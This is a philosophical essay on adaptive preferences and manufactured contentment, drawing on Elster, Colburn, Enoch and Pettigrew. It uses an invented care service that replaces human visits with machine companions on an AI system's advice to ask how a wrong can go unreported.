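# Adaptive preferences and manufactured contentment: how a moral wrong can go without complaint

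## What adaptive preferences have to do with moral complaint

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach a bunch of grapes and walks off saying that they were sour anyway. Philosophers and economists would say the fox has an adaptive preference, which is a preference someone has because better options were, or seemed, out of reach. The idea matters in moral philosophy, welfare economics and development work because people in these fields often judge how well someone is doing by whether she has what she wants. Anyone who has learned to want little will therefore be judged to be doing fairly well.

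The term, in this sense, comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. His *Sour grapes* (1983, online 2016) has as its epigraph La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends by asking whether the fox did not do better than complain. Elster challenges utilitarianism, the view that the right action or policy is the one that produces the most total welfare. He asks why the satisfaction of wants should decide what is just if people's wants adjust to what they can get. Suppose someone must decide whether to keep the fox away from the grapes. The fox thinks they are sour, so a utilitarian who measures welfare by wants will see no loss in excluding him. But he thinks so only because he was convinced that he would never have them, which means the exclusion produced the preference that seems to justify it.

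Suppose two foxes are alike in every way, except that one grew up beside a low vine and the other beside a high wall with grapes on top. If asked whether grapes matter, the first says yes and the second says no. A planner who gives each fox what it wants will leave both where they are, and would have done the same if they had been born in each other's places. If wants adjusted completely to circumstances, the planner would approve any existing distribution. If they adjust only partly, the planner only underestimates what the second fox has lost.

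Adaptive preferences are an especially serious problem for utilitarians because utilitarianism ignores so much information about people. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, which also includes an early version of Elster's argument, describe a moral principle as a requirement to ignore certain kinds of information. Once a utilitarian has noted a person's level of utility, nothing else about her counts directly, including how she came to be satisfied. Sen and Williams compare this to the way a study of national petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks. They also find it odd to hold the weaker view that a thing matters morally only if somebody wants it at least a little. On that view, something could be highly valuable while a trace of desire for it remained and worthless as soon as that trace disappeared, which adaptation can bring about.

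Elster thought the problem affected every theory of justice that relies on what people want. Even John Rawls, who compares people by their shares of "primary goods" (rights, income and other things useful whatever a person's aims), needs preferences to rank two bundles when neither contains more of everything.

A defender of want satisfaction can reply that few people think satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) observes. Several philosophers defend more refined versions. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, sets out the best known, on which what is good for us is getting what we would want if we knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. This handles the case of a fox who is wrong about how the grapes taste, but it deals less well with a fox who knows they are sweet and has stopped caring.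 Schaller, in *Why Preference Satisfaction Cannot Ground an Egalitarian Theory of Justice*, concludes that neither actual nor idealised preferences can ground claims to a share, because of sour grapes, because people value things more once they own them, and because some wants have no limit. He thinks an egalitarian needs a standard of what people are entitled to that does not depend on their preferences at all. Whether or not he is right, the dispute has moved from what people want to what others owe them, which is also the subject of a moral complaint.

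### Wants, feelings and claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. A preference belongs to someone, unlike the impersonal judgement that X is better than Y, and both differ from statements of fact. A normative conclusion is about what is good, right or owed to someone. The fact that a widow prefers television to visitors does not establish the normative conclusion that television is all anyone owes her.

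Satisfaction can mean that a desire is fulfilled or that a person feels satisfied, and the two are easily confused. On the standard theory, as Heathwood explains, a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, even if the person does not know about it or feel anything. A woman who wants her estranged brother to recover from an illness has her desire satisfied when he does, even if no one ever tells her and she goes on worrying. Surveys measure the feeling, which a person can have even when the desire has not been fulfilled, as when a man feels secure about savings he has already lost.

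Cordaro, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Contentment and Self-acceptance*, define contentment as the emotion people feel when they perceive the present situation as complete as it is. In their six studies, contentment was associated with self-acceptance and wellbeing, so there is no reason to treat it as a sign that something is wrong. But because the definition depends on perception, a person can be content with a situation that isn't complete.

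A moral complaint is a claim, made by someone or on their behalf, that another party has wronged them. A hospital patient who says that her soup is cold is only reporting a discomfort. If she says that the ward broke its promise of a hot meal, she is making a moral complaint, which would stand even if she happened to like cold soup. Philosophers call the duty behind such a claim a directed duty, because it is owed to somebody in particular. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* uses the example of a promise: if J promises S to do something, J owes it to S to do it, and S has a standing that bystanders lack. This is awkward in practice, because the person with the best standing to object is also the person whose wants may have adapted.

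### Satisfied and wronged, dissatisfied and not wronged

An accountant who skims a little money each year from a trusting client wrongs her, even if she is pleased with his work. She doesn't complain because she doesn't know about the theft, which she would discover if she looked at the books.

In other cases, the person knows all the facts. Richard Pettigrew describes one in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. A visitor admires an ornament, and the owner sincerely offers it as a gift. She always wants others to have what they want, and on reflection she endorses being like that, but she became like that because her family punished her whenever she sought something for her own enjoyment. Pettigrew thinks it is still wrong to take the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than taking it without an offer and surely less wrong than taking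 it under threat. He attributes the wrong to how her preference was formed, since the same generosity could be admirable if it had formed another way. One objection is that a visitor who declines the gift for this reason treats her considered word as worth less than other people's, which she might reasonably resent. But if Pettigrew is right, a visitor who accepts the gift wrongs her even though she gets what she wants and is under no illusion about the ornament.

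Sen and Williams argue that freedom can be valuable to a person living under a severely oppressive regime even if she lacks the courage to desire it or the experience to think of desiring it. They add that a fair deal may matter even to someone who does not specifically want one.

Sen and Williams also describe the reverse case, in which someone is upset but has not been wronged. Mr A does not wish to read a certain book, and wishes even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. She reads it and he is upset. A may have a right to decide what he reads, but he has no right to decide what she reads. The stronger of his two desires therefore need not carry more moral weight, and his distress, though real, gives him no complaint against her. Sen and Williams report that the economist James Mirrlees would ignore some effects of this sort, on the ground that A "could just decide not to be unhappy".

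That is advice to adapt, and in A's case it seems fair enough. The same advice would insult a woman who is hungry because her employer has withheld her wages. Whether an adaptation is troubling therefore depends at least partly on whether the person had a claim to what she has stopped wanting, and her present state of mind cannot settle that.

### Adapted, persuaded or afraid

Consider a tenant whose landlord has not repaired the heating for years, and who tells a housing inspector that she has no complaints.

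She may have adapted. She stopped thinking about having a warm flat, took up thick jumpers and early nights, and now says, sincerely, that she does not care for stuffy rooms. Nobody set out to cause this. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes Amartya Sen's description of the general condition, in which someone who is ill-fed, unsheltered and sick can rank high in happiness after learning to have "realistic" desires and to take pleasure in "small mercies". Some people really do like a cold bedroom, though, and Robeyns also warns against finding adaptation where there is none.

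In a second version of the story, the landlord tells tenants in a monthly newsletter that cool rooms are good for the lungs and that the block across the road is even colder. The tenant believes this and feels rather lucky. This is manufactured contentment, which is satisfaction that another party or a system produces by influencing what people want, believe or compare themselves with. Elster distinguishes it from adaptation proper, which comes from within the person. In his essay for Sen and Williams, he quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggests that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires one wants them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. He argues that although contented subjects are convenient for a ruler, they become contented because they themselves find frustration unbearable.

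His doubt relies on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in classical antiquity, and it is weaker outside that setting. No ancient ruler could test a thousand messages on a thousand people and keep the ones that worked. Manufactured contentment also doesn't require a plan. A landlord who reprints whichever newsletter brings in the fewest repair requests may persuade his tenants without meaning to.

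Alternatively, the tenant may want the heating as much as ever but say otherwise out of fear, because her landlord evicts people who make trouble. This is called preference falsification, which means publicly stating a preference one does not hold, usually because the true one is risky to voice. It hides the complaint without removing it, so an anonymous form or a change of landlord could bring it out. The tenant who has adapted and the one who believes the newsletter would not complain even on an anonymous form.

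However, fear can turn into genuine contentment. Pettigrew suggests that people sometimes protect themselves by acquiring the preferences their society demands, because someone who really has those preferences won't slip up and attract punishment. A tenant who is afraid to complain about a broken boiler when an inspector first visits may be content ten years later, even though the boiler is still broken.

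### Complaints and ratings as an error signal

Hospital managers cannot watch every ward or measure wrongs directly, so they rely on patients to report them. Complaints are easy to collect, identify a particular place and time, and come from the people who know most about what happened. Managers, regulators and elected officials therefore reasonably take a rise in complaints to mean that something has gone wrong and a fall to mean that it has been put right. AI developers rely on people's judgments in a similar way. In one common method of training a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers fit a reward function, a numerical scoring rule, to those choices, then train the chatbot to score as high as it can. User ratings can provide more such judgments once the product is on sale. This process counts a bad answer as good if it pleased the person rating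 it. Both arrangements work fairly well as long as the practice under review doesn't change people's readiness to object. If it makes them less ready to object, complaints can fall while the wrong continues, much as a thermostat mounted just above a radiator turns the heating off while the rest of the room is cold.

### An invented example: the care service

In an invented case, a care service looks after several thousand frail old people who live alone. Its staff visit each of them several times a week, and part of every visit is just for company. For years the managers have used an AI system to plan rotas and check medicines. It has seldom been wrong, and they have come to trust it. When money runs short, they ask it what the service owes its clients, and it advises that frail old people have no claim on human company if they are comfortable and entertained. The managers find this reasoning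 persuasive and replace the visits with machine companions, which chat, play music, remember birthdays and call a nurse when one is needed. Ten years later, satisfaction is high and complaints are rare.

Nobody in this story has threatened the clients or lied to them about the change. The managers took a normative conclusion from the AI system, and evidence about the companions' effects would not be enough to check it. Even if a careful trial found that clients with machine companions were as cheerful as clients with visitors, it would not settle what the service owed its clients.

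For the sake of argument, we will assume that the AI system's conclusion is wrong. The old people do have a claim on human company, comfort and entertainment do not meet it, and the service wrongs them every week that it sends nobody. Many people would dispute this, and nothing in the example proves it, but assuming it leaves only the question of how anyone in or around the service would find out about the wrong. A reader who thinks the AI system was right can substitute another duty that a care service might wrongly conclude it does not have, such as telling clients the truth about their health, because the difficulty of finding out does not depend on the duty.

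## How wants adjust to what is available

A client of the care service who missed her visitors in the first year may no longer miss them in the tenth. Elster's mechanism explains how this can happen without anyone, including the client, intending it.

The adjustment begins when an option closes, or when a person becomes convinced that it has. She still wants it, and the frustration is hard to bear. In his essay for Sen and Williams, Elster links this strain to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash with one another or with the facts. The strain eases because she comes to value the closed option less. Elster attributes this change to a drive rather than a desire or a decision. It is a causal process that goes on, in his phrase, "behind my back", and she neither intends it nor notices it.

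Because nobody directs this process, it can go too far. Elster thinks it tends to, leaving people meeker than their situation requires. For example, a client who only needed to stop longing for visitors might come to find the thought of them a nuisance. He also thinks people usually adapt by thinking less of what they can't have, and seldom by finding new merit in what they can.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people adjust their wants in this way even when they played no part in removing the option. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, report two studies of political and social outcomes for which the participants were not responsible. Participants adjusted how desirable they judged an event to be before it happened. They had no choice of their own to justify, whereas the need to justify a choice is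 the usual explanation for why someone praises a car she has just bought.

Elster's evidence for blind drives includes people who, unlike the fox, want what they don't have, such as a man who longs for Paris when he is in London and for London when he is in Paris. Nobody would choose to have such wants. However, Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, points out that this man can travel whenever he likes, so he is not the fox's exact opposite. His preferences depend on where he is, while the fox's depend on what he can reach. The care service's clients could be like either. If a client has stopped wanting visitors because she can't have them, offering her visits might be enough to make her want them again. If she prefers the machine companion because she lives with it every day, the offer alone might change nothing, and she would need to have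 some visits first.

### One missed promotion

Wants and possibilities can match in other ways too. Elster describes a man who fails to get a promotion he badly wanted, and we can extend this example to cover the main alternatives. If the man adapts, he comes to feel that the top job was not worth having anyway.

He might instead see that he is frustrated, understand why, and set about changing what he wants. In Elster's version, he reorganises his life to enjoy the leisure that his less prestigious job allows. This is character planning, the deliberate training of one's wants to fit what is possible. Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend it. The man acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. He also tends to think more highly of what he has, whereas the man who adapts thinks less of what he missed.

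Or he might stop wanting the job because he learns more about it. Suppose he stands in for his boss for six months and discovers that the job consists of budget meetings. Elster's example of learning is a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city, moves, and then prefers it. The labourer may have discovered the city's merits, or he may just have got used to it. Elster suggests testing this by imagining that he is sent back to the farm. He would return to his old preference if he had only got used to the city, but keep the new one if he had learned something. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, because some addicts' preferences do not reverse either, and because people can unlearn a lesson by learning more.

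In precommitment, the man restricts his own options on purpose. Years ago he turned down the training course that the top job requires, because he wanted to spend his evenings with his children and distrusted his own ambition. His preference caused the restriction, whereas in adaptation the restriction causes the preference. But precommitment can lead to adaptation. Elster observes that some couples marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, and the barrier may then start to shape their feelings. Other couples refuse to marry because they want to be certain that no such barrier has shaped theirs.

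Manipulation requires another person. The man's employer would rather keep him in his current job, and often remarks on how miserable the managers look. If the man loses interest in promotion because of these remarks, someone else has caused the change, as with the tenant who believed her landlord's newsletter.

Finally, he might give up. He stops applying, but he still thinks the top job is better and would take it if offered. Most people would call this resignation, and it changes what he does without changing what he prefers. Elster, however, uses "habituation and resignation" to describe adaptive change itself. A man who is resigned in the everyday sense may still have a grievance to report, like the tenant who was too frightened to complain.

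Elster concedes that we generally cannot tell adaptation from character planning by looking at the resulting preference. We have to look at how the person came to have it, but most surveys record only the preference itself.

### Why it matters whether the person chose to adjust

Elster thinks that character planning is compatible with autonomy but that adaptation is not. Autonomy here means governing one's life by wants that are one's own. He reaches this view through a puzzle about freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin observed that if freedom meant satisfying one's desires, people could become freer by getting rid of desires, and a ruler could free his subjects by conditioning them out of any desire he had decided not to satisfy. Berlin rejected this and held that freedom depends on which options are open, including options a person does not want now but might come to want.

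Elster thinks Berlin overlooked the possibility that someone can adjust her wants to what is available and still be free. The conditioned subjects are not free, because the ruler shaped their wants, and neither are people whose wants have shrunk without their noticing. But someone who consciously trains herself to want only what she can get has chosen for herself how to fit her wants to the world. If she then gets everything she wants, Elster is willing to call her free, because he thinks being free means being free to do all the things one autonomously wants to do.

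This depends on what makes a want autonomous, which Elster says he cannot define. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that this makes his account circular. In Elster's book, autonomous wants are those not produced by any mechanism on a list of suspect ones, so he cannot appeal to autonomy to explain why adaptation belongs on the list.

Colburn also finds three versions of the line between adaptation and character planning, none of which works as it stands. The first contrasts caused changes with intended ones, but planned wants have causes too. The second contrasts unconscious changes with conscious ones, which condemns the desire for food or sleep, since people hardly ever cultivate those desires on purpose. The third and most promising contrasts wants shaped by drives with wants shaped by second-order desires. Against it, Colburn uses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's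 case of an oppressed wife who wants to have only obedient desires, and who unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A second-order desire shaped her wants, but she seems no freer for it. Colburn and other later writers have tried to explain more exactly what adaptation does to autonomy.

Elster offers a practical test even without a definition. If a person wants to do something and knows that she is free to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. A client who picks the machine companion when she knows she could have a visitor instead would pass. However, the test rules out only adaptation, and a clever advertisement may still have led her to pick the companion. The test also seems to assume that an adapted want recovers as soon as the option becomes available again. After ten years without visitors, a client might refuse the first one offered because of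 a preference she formed when none were available.

For people who have no alternatives, Elster describes a weaker kind of evidence. Someone who wants many things she can't have probably doesn't habitually adapt her wants to what is available, so we have some reason to trust her when she says she likes something she has to accept anyway. By this reasoning, a client who complains about the food, the heating and the buses but likes her machine companion gives better evidence in the companion's favor than a client who is pleased with everything.

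### A condition on reversals

In *Sour grapes*, Elster also tentatively proposes a formal condition that autonomous preferences should meet. If a person strictly prefers x to y when she can choose from one set of options, she should not strictly prefer y to x when she can choose from a different set. She may become indifferent between x and y. The condition applies even when one or both of them are unavailable to her.

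Suppose an old man ranks three ways to spend an afternoon. While all three are available, he likes a visit best, then a phone call, then television. After a while, the visits stop. The table shows two ways his ranking might change.

| Feasible set | His ranking | Elster's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Visit, call, television | Visit > call > television | (starting point) |
| Call, television | Visit = call > television | Passes |
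| Call, television | Call > visit > television | Fails |

He passes the test if he used to prefer visits to calls and is now indifferent between them, because his preference has not reversed. He fails if he strictly preferred visits when he could have both and strictly prefers calls now that he can't.

The fall into indifference can be allowed, though this may seem odd, since he has still stopped preferring visits because he lost them. Once he values a call as highly as a visit, a call leaves him with nothing to pine for, and there is not much point in keeping up fine distinctions among things one cannot have. A sensible character planner could aim for indifference and stop there. Ranking calls above visits goes further than relief from frustration requires, and Elster associates such overshooting with blind adaptation.

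Gradual changes can easily get around the condition. Suppose the man at first prefers visits to calls. The service cuts visits to one a month, and he becomes indifferent between the two. A year later it ends visits, and he comes to prefer calls. Neither step reverses a strict preference, so each meets the condition. Only comparing his last ranking with his first reveals the reversal, and that requires someone to have recorded the first.

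A preference can also fail the condition for good reasons. The man who stood in for his boss reversed his ranking of two jobs because he had learned what one of them was like. Mongin finds a similar difficulty in Elster's discussion of the Industrial Revolution, which compares preindustrial society, the industrial society people got, and a fairer industrial society they did not get. After industrialisation, people thought less of the society they had because they could imagine the fairer one. Elster counts this as a gain in autonomy, since people who want something better than what they can get have evidently not adapted to it. But Mongin points out that people in this example also reverse their ranking of the preindustrial society and the industrial one they got, which the condition forbids. It therefore seems safer to treat a reversal as a reason to ask what happened than as proof that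 a preference is not autonomous.

### Disliking grapes and thinking them sour

The man who missed his promotion might also say that his superiors are afraid of his ability. Elster classes this as wishful thinking or rationalisation, which relieves frustration by changing how a person perceives his situation but not how he evaluates it, so the man still thinks the top job is worth having. Elster notes that, strictly speaking, the fox in La Fontaine's version belongs here too, because he says that the grapes are too green. He has a false belief about these grapes but may like ripe ones as much as ever.

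Hill (2007), in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, argues that existing theories of preference change do not give a clear account of cases like the fox's. He compares three models of such cases, focusing on how decisions in different situations are related. An example shows why looking at one decision is not enough. Suppose that for a fox a sweet grape is worth 10, a sour one −2, and walking away 0. At first he is 90 per cent sure that the grapes are sweet, so trying them has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8, and he jumps. After he fails, one of two things might change.

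His belief might change, so that he now gives the grapes only a 10 per cent chance of being sweet. Their expected value drops to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. Or his taste might change, so that he still gives them a 90 per cent chance of being sweet, but a sweet grape is now worth −1 to him. Their expected value is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1. Either way he walks off, and an observer who saw only that could not tell whether his belief or his taste had changed.

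Suppose a bird drops one of the grapes and the fox finds that it is sweet. If he had come to believe the grapes were sour, they are worth 10 to him again and he looks for a ladder. If he had instead come to dislike grapes, the discovery changes nothing, because he already thought they were sweet. Information can undo the belief that the grapes are sour, but by itself it cannot undo a dislike of grapes. Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* draws the same kind of distinction between "extrinsic, belief-induced" changes in preference and "intrinsic" ones.

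Some cases fall in between. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* distinguishes between changes that come from new information and changes in a person's prior beliefs, the assumptions she uses to interpret new information. A fox who has decided that birds always exaggerate will not believe a bird who tells him the grapes are sweet. More evidence or a different messenger might still persuade him. If he believes the grapes are sour because thinking otherwise is painful, he will have the same motive to doubt the next report as long as the vine stays out of reach.

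How to help a client who says that visitors only ever tired her out depends on whether she is misremembering or has lost her taste for company. If she is misremembering, one good afternoon could correct her. But if she remembers the visits accurately and no longer enjoys company, telling her how pleasant they were will not help. She might recover the taste by having company again for a few months, although at first she would not want to try.

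### Two surveys, two verdicts

Suppose the care service asks its clients to rate visits and machine companions out of ten, before the change and again ten years later. The averages below are invented.

| Date of survey | Visits | Machine companions | Effect of replacing visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Ten years later | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Replacing the visits makes the clients 3 points worse off by their earlier preferences but 2 points better off by their later ones, and every client may have answered honestly both times. A manager can defend the policy by choosing the later survey. The same problem arises for AI systems that learn from the ratings of people whose wants they have influenced.

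Some utilitarians could reply that neither row makes the right comparison, and that we should compare the clients' satisfaction with visits when they had them (8) with their satisfaction with companions now (6), which gives a loss of 2. As Elster explains, this reply is open only to cardinal utilitarians, who measure how strong a preference is, and he thinks they face more serious problems elsewhere. An ordinal utilitarian has only the clients' rankings, and the clients rank whichever arrangement they have higher. The reply also depends on how far the clients have adapted. If they had adapted further and rated their companions 9, the loss of 2 would have become a gain of 1.

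By the later survey, the clients have tried both arrangements, whereas their first rating of machine companions was a guess. Mongin raises a related worry about Elster's Industrial Revolution example, which requires preindustrial people to evaluate a society they had not yet seen. Elster would agree that the clients' later view deserves more weight if they have learned that the companions are more patient than they expected, but it does not if they have only got used to them. The survey averages are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

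The managers could apply Elster's test for the farm labourer by giving some clients their visits back for long enough to get used to them. If those clients' ratings drift back towards 8 and 5, the service has good evidence that they had adapted. Elster worries, however, that people who are moved back and forth to inform their preferences would gain information and lose character. The managers would also be changing frail people's care for the sake of a measurement, although they might reasonably answer that they had already changed it once to save money.

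People can also become less content when their prospects improve. Elster discusses a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of US servicemen in the Second World War, that men were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that frequent promotions encouraged excessive hopes. Elster suggests that the men may instead have been released from adaptive preferences, because promotion had become common and fair enough to be worth wanting again. A utilitarian might dismiss frustration that comes from false hopes as irrational, but to dismiss frustration that comes from wanting more, he would have to judge the wants themselves, which goes beyond the standard theory. A commander who took the men's frustration as a sign of failure might make promotion rarer and find that they became more satisfied.

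## Objections to how an adapted preference was formed

Two clients of the care service say they would rather have a machine companion than a visitor. The first had both for several years, found the visitors tiring and asked them to stop coming. The service withdrew the second client's visits, and she lost interest in them over the next ten years. Many philosophers think the second client's contentment deserves less trust than the first's because of how she came to have it. They can hold this view without claiming that machine companions are bad for anyone, but they have to say which histories make a preference suspect, since upbringing, luck and other people influence nearly everything anyone wants.

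### Influence that has to stay hidden

Elster could not explain why adaptation damages autonomy, and Colburn tries to do so. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person must meet two conditions to decide for herself. The first is endorsement, meaning that she would judge what she pursues to be valuable if she reflected on it. She need not actually reflect. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever weighing it against music. She still meets this condition because she could have explained her choice if asked. The second condition is independence, meaning that her reflection must be free of influences that would stop the decision from being hers.

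Colburn proposes that covert influences are one such kind. An influence on a preference is covert if it can explain the preference only while it is hidden from the person. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film and the audience want ice cream at the interval. If the manager then tells them what he did, a customer may find her own reasons for wanting ice cream, and those reasons now explain why she wants it. Or she may disown the desire, which then becomes an unwanted craving. Either way, the adverts no longer explain a preference that she sincerely holds as her own.

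Hunger and sleepiness pass the test set by this definition. Most people never think about what causes them, but they would be just as hungry or sleepy if they learned the causes. Colburn argues that adaptation fails the test. The fox explains his lack of interest in the grapes by saying they are sour, and he could not keep giving that explanation if he realised that he called them sour only because he couldn't reach them. Character planning passes because the person does it knowingly.

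Colburn thinks covert influence undermines autonomy because it takes away the authority a person's account of herself usually has. If someone practises the harp because she thinks playing well is worthwhile, an observer explaining why she practises will normally mention that belief. But if a cult has brainwashed her, the observer will disregard her claim to have discovered the truth.

We can test the argument by telling the second client her history. Suppose she agrees that she used to enjoy visitors and lost interest when they stopped coming, but still prefers the companion because it is patient and never has to rush off. If these reasons now explain her preference, covert influence no longer does, and Colburn's objection no longer applies. However, people easily think of reasons for what they already want. The cinema audience could give reasons for wanting ice cream without showing that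 they would have wanted any if the manager had not altered the film.

She might instead give no new reasons and say only that she got out of the habit of company and doesn't miss it. The end of the visits would then still explain her preference even though she knows about it, so the influence was never covert in Colburn's sense. His argument therefore works best for a fox who has talked himself into believing that the grapes are sour, and it may not work for one who knows they are sweet but has lost his taste for them.

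Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, claims that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. Some covert influences seem harmless. A man might warm to a new neighbour because she laughs like his late sister, and the warmth might fade if he noticed this, but few people would say that he should distrust the friendship. An influence can also be troubling when it is open. The tenant who believes her landlord's newsletter about cool rooms could name it as her source and still believe it. Colburn can accept this, since he claims only that covert influence is one threat to independence among others. But a full explanation of what is wrong in the tenant's case would presumably mention that the landlord owes her a working heater.

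### Preferences that come from injustice

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) includes what people owe one another in the test. He starts by observing that consent is important but often suspect. It can turn a theft into a gift, but a man who hands his wallet to an armed robber has not made the robber its owner. Enoch thinks consent matters mainly because autonomy is valuable, and he distinguishes two values called autonomy. One is sovereignty, which a person has over a matter if she has the last word on it. The other is non-alienation, which she has if her deep commitments determine how it goes. Suppose a woman is determined to quit smoking but keeps giving in, and a friend hides her cigarettes. Her life may now fit her commitments better, but her friend has overridden her sovereignty.

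A person can make a choice that fits her values without it fitting because the choice was hers. *How nudging upsets autonomy* argues that this is what is wrong with even the best cases of nudging, where the choice fits because someone steered her towards it. A machine companion that steered a client only towards things she would approve of might be open to the same objection.

Enoch also narrows the idea of an adaptive preference. He describes a teenager whose first choice is to be a great composer, her second a philosopher, and her third a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent for composing. If she now chooses philosophy over law, her preference has not adapted, because she always ranked them that way. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy even to being a great composer, without learning anything that makes either career more or less attractive. By this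 standard, a client who says that a machine companion is better than an empty room has not adapted.

Enoch thinks adaptive preferences are often irrational in one respect, because they are based on what philosophers call reasons of the wrong kind. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, a teenager who finds it painful to want to compose has a reason to stop wanting it, but her pain is not evidence about whether composing is worth wanting. Enoch doubts that this flaw matters much morally or politically. Adapting may still be wise, and for someone living under oppression it may be a way to survive. The adapted preference is also still the teenager's own. If she gives a friend her musical instruments because she now prefers philosophy, the friend has not stolen them.

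Enoch reaches a different verdict about a woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement and feels no inner conflict about it. She also makes the final decision about what she eats, so her sovereignty is intact. But Enoch thinks she isn't shaping her own life when she refuses food, because she has this preference only as a result of a social order that violates her rights. He concludes that a preference lacks autonomy, in the sense of non-alienation, if injustice towards the person helped to produce it in the appropriate way. The fox's preference changed because the vine was high, which was not an injustice to him. If he had been entitled to grapes within his reach and Aesop had moved them, the same change of preference would have lacked autonomy. The deficit grows with the seriousness of the injustice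 and with how much it contributed to the preference.

Enoch denies that this insults the woman, since the fault lies in her situation. He says he follows the lead of Terlazzo, who has a similar aim in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*. Terlazzo judges the options a person had rather than the one the person ends up preferring. A critic can then say that a woman's circumstances left her insufficiently autonomous without calling any way of life non-autonomous in itself.

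The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes cases like one Enoch imagines, in which a kidnapper locks him for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and he comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping caused this love, but it seems no less his own. Enoch suggests that, for the phrase to apply, the process that forms a preference must be sensitive to the fact that the circumstances are unjust, though he admits that this doesn't make everything clear.

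Read strictly, the suggestion excludes too much. Suppose a landslide had cut off some of the care service's clients from visitors, and they had lost interest in visitors just as the other clients did. Then the injustice of withdrawing the visits made no difference to how people adapted. The same is true of the fox whose grapes Aesop moved, since he would have adapted in the same way if the wind had moved them. A looser reading, on which a preference lacks autonomy if a wrong took away something the person was entitled to and she then stopped wanting it, would fit both of Enoch's examples. The fox stopped wanting the grapes that Aesop took, whereas the prisoner lost his freedom and came to love something else, the piano.

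On either reading, we can't use the criterion to find out whether a wrong has occurred. Suppose the care service's managers apply Enoch's test honestly. They believe, on the AI system's advice, that their clients never had a claim on human company. So they will conclude that the clients, like the fox, adapted to a change that wronged no one, and that their contentment is unobjectionable.

### Pettigrew's counterexamples and his own proposal

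Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, argues that an unjust society can produce autonomous preferences. In Pettigrew's example, a gay man in a severely homophobic society prizes his self-sufficiency, but realises that he cannot end the persecution alone and grudgingly joins an activist group. Over the years he comes to value working with others so much that he would now choose it even if he could succeed by himself. This preference is adaptive and results from oppression, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the choices the man bases on it non-autonomous.

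Pettigrew's second example is a sexist society that thinks boys have innate wisdom and never corrects them. It criticises and punishes girls when they are selfish, cruel or violent. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with good ones. Pettigrew thinks the society treats the women unjustly, but he is reluctant to say that their good values lack any autonomy.

Enoch could reply that the activist may have made her preference her own. He allows that a person can do this by later endorsing a non-autonomous preference, perhaps once she understands where it came from. The looser reading of his criterion might also help. Oppression wrongs the activist in many ways, but nobody was entitled to the power to end it single-handed. The girls were not entitled to be cruel without correction either, even if it was unjust to correct only them. So neither the activist nor the women have stopped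 wanting something that a wrong took from them.

Pettigrew's other objection is that the account may be circular. He imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others and those open to men reward pursuing one's own interests. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, and everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, not counting any that have adapted in the bad way. But whether preferences have adapted in the bad way depends, on Enoch's account, on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there might therefore be no fact of the matter, rather than one that is hard to discover.

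This objection applies only when what people are owed depends on what they want. If a lease requires the landlord to heat the flat, he wrongs the tenant by leaving it cold, and we can establish this without first deciding whether her preference for cold rooms is autonomous. We could say the same of the care service if old people are owed company whether or not they want it. Schaller thinks egalitarians need a standard of entitlement that doesn't depend on preferences. Such a standard would avoid the circularity, but a utilitarian who measures welfare by wants doesn't have one.

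The 2024 paper does not offer a replacement for Enoch's criterion, but Pettigrew proposes one in his 2026 essay on the Blog of the APA. He thinks that when unjust social pressure leads to a preference, what matters is how the preference formed and how much room that process left for the person's own agency. The owner of the ornament had little room, because her family punished her for wanting things. Another of his examples is a patient who consents to risky surgery because her society has always taught her that only productive lives are valuable. Nobody threatens her, so she has room to think, but she lacks the resources to do it well, such as access to other ways of thinking. In both cases Pettigrew considers the consent less than fully effective.

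Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who has never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. Caring for the child makes Holt pay attention to what raising one involves, and Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective, because the pressure, though unjust, gave Holt long experience of raising a child and left Holt to decide what to make of it.

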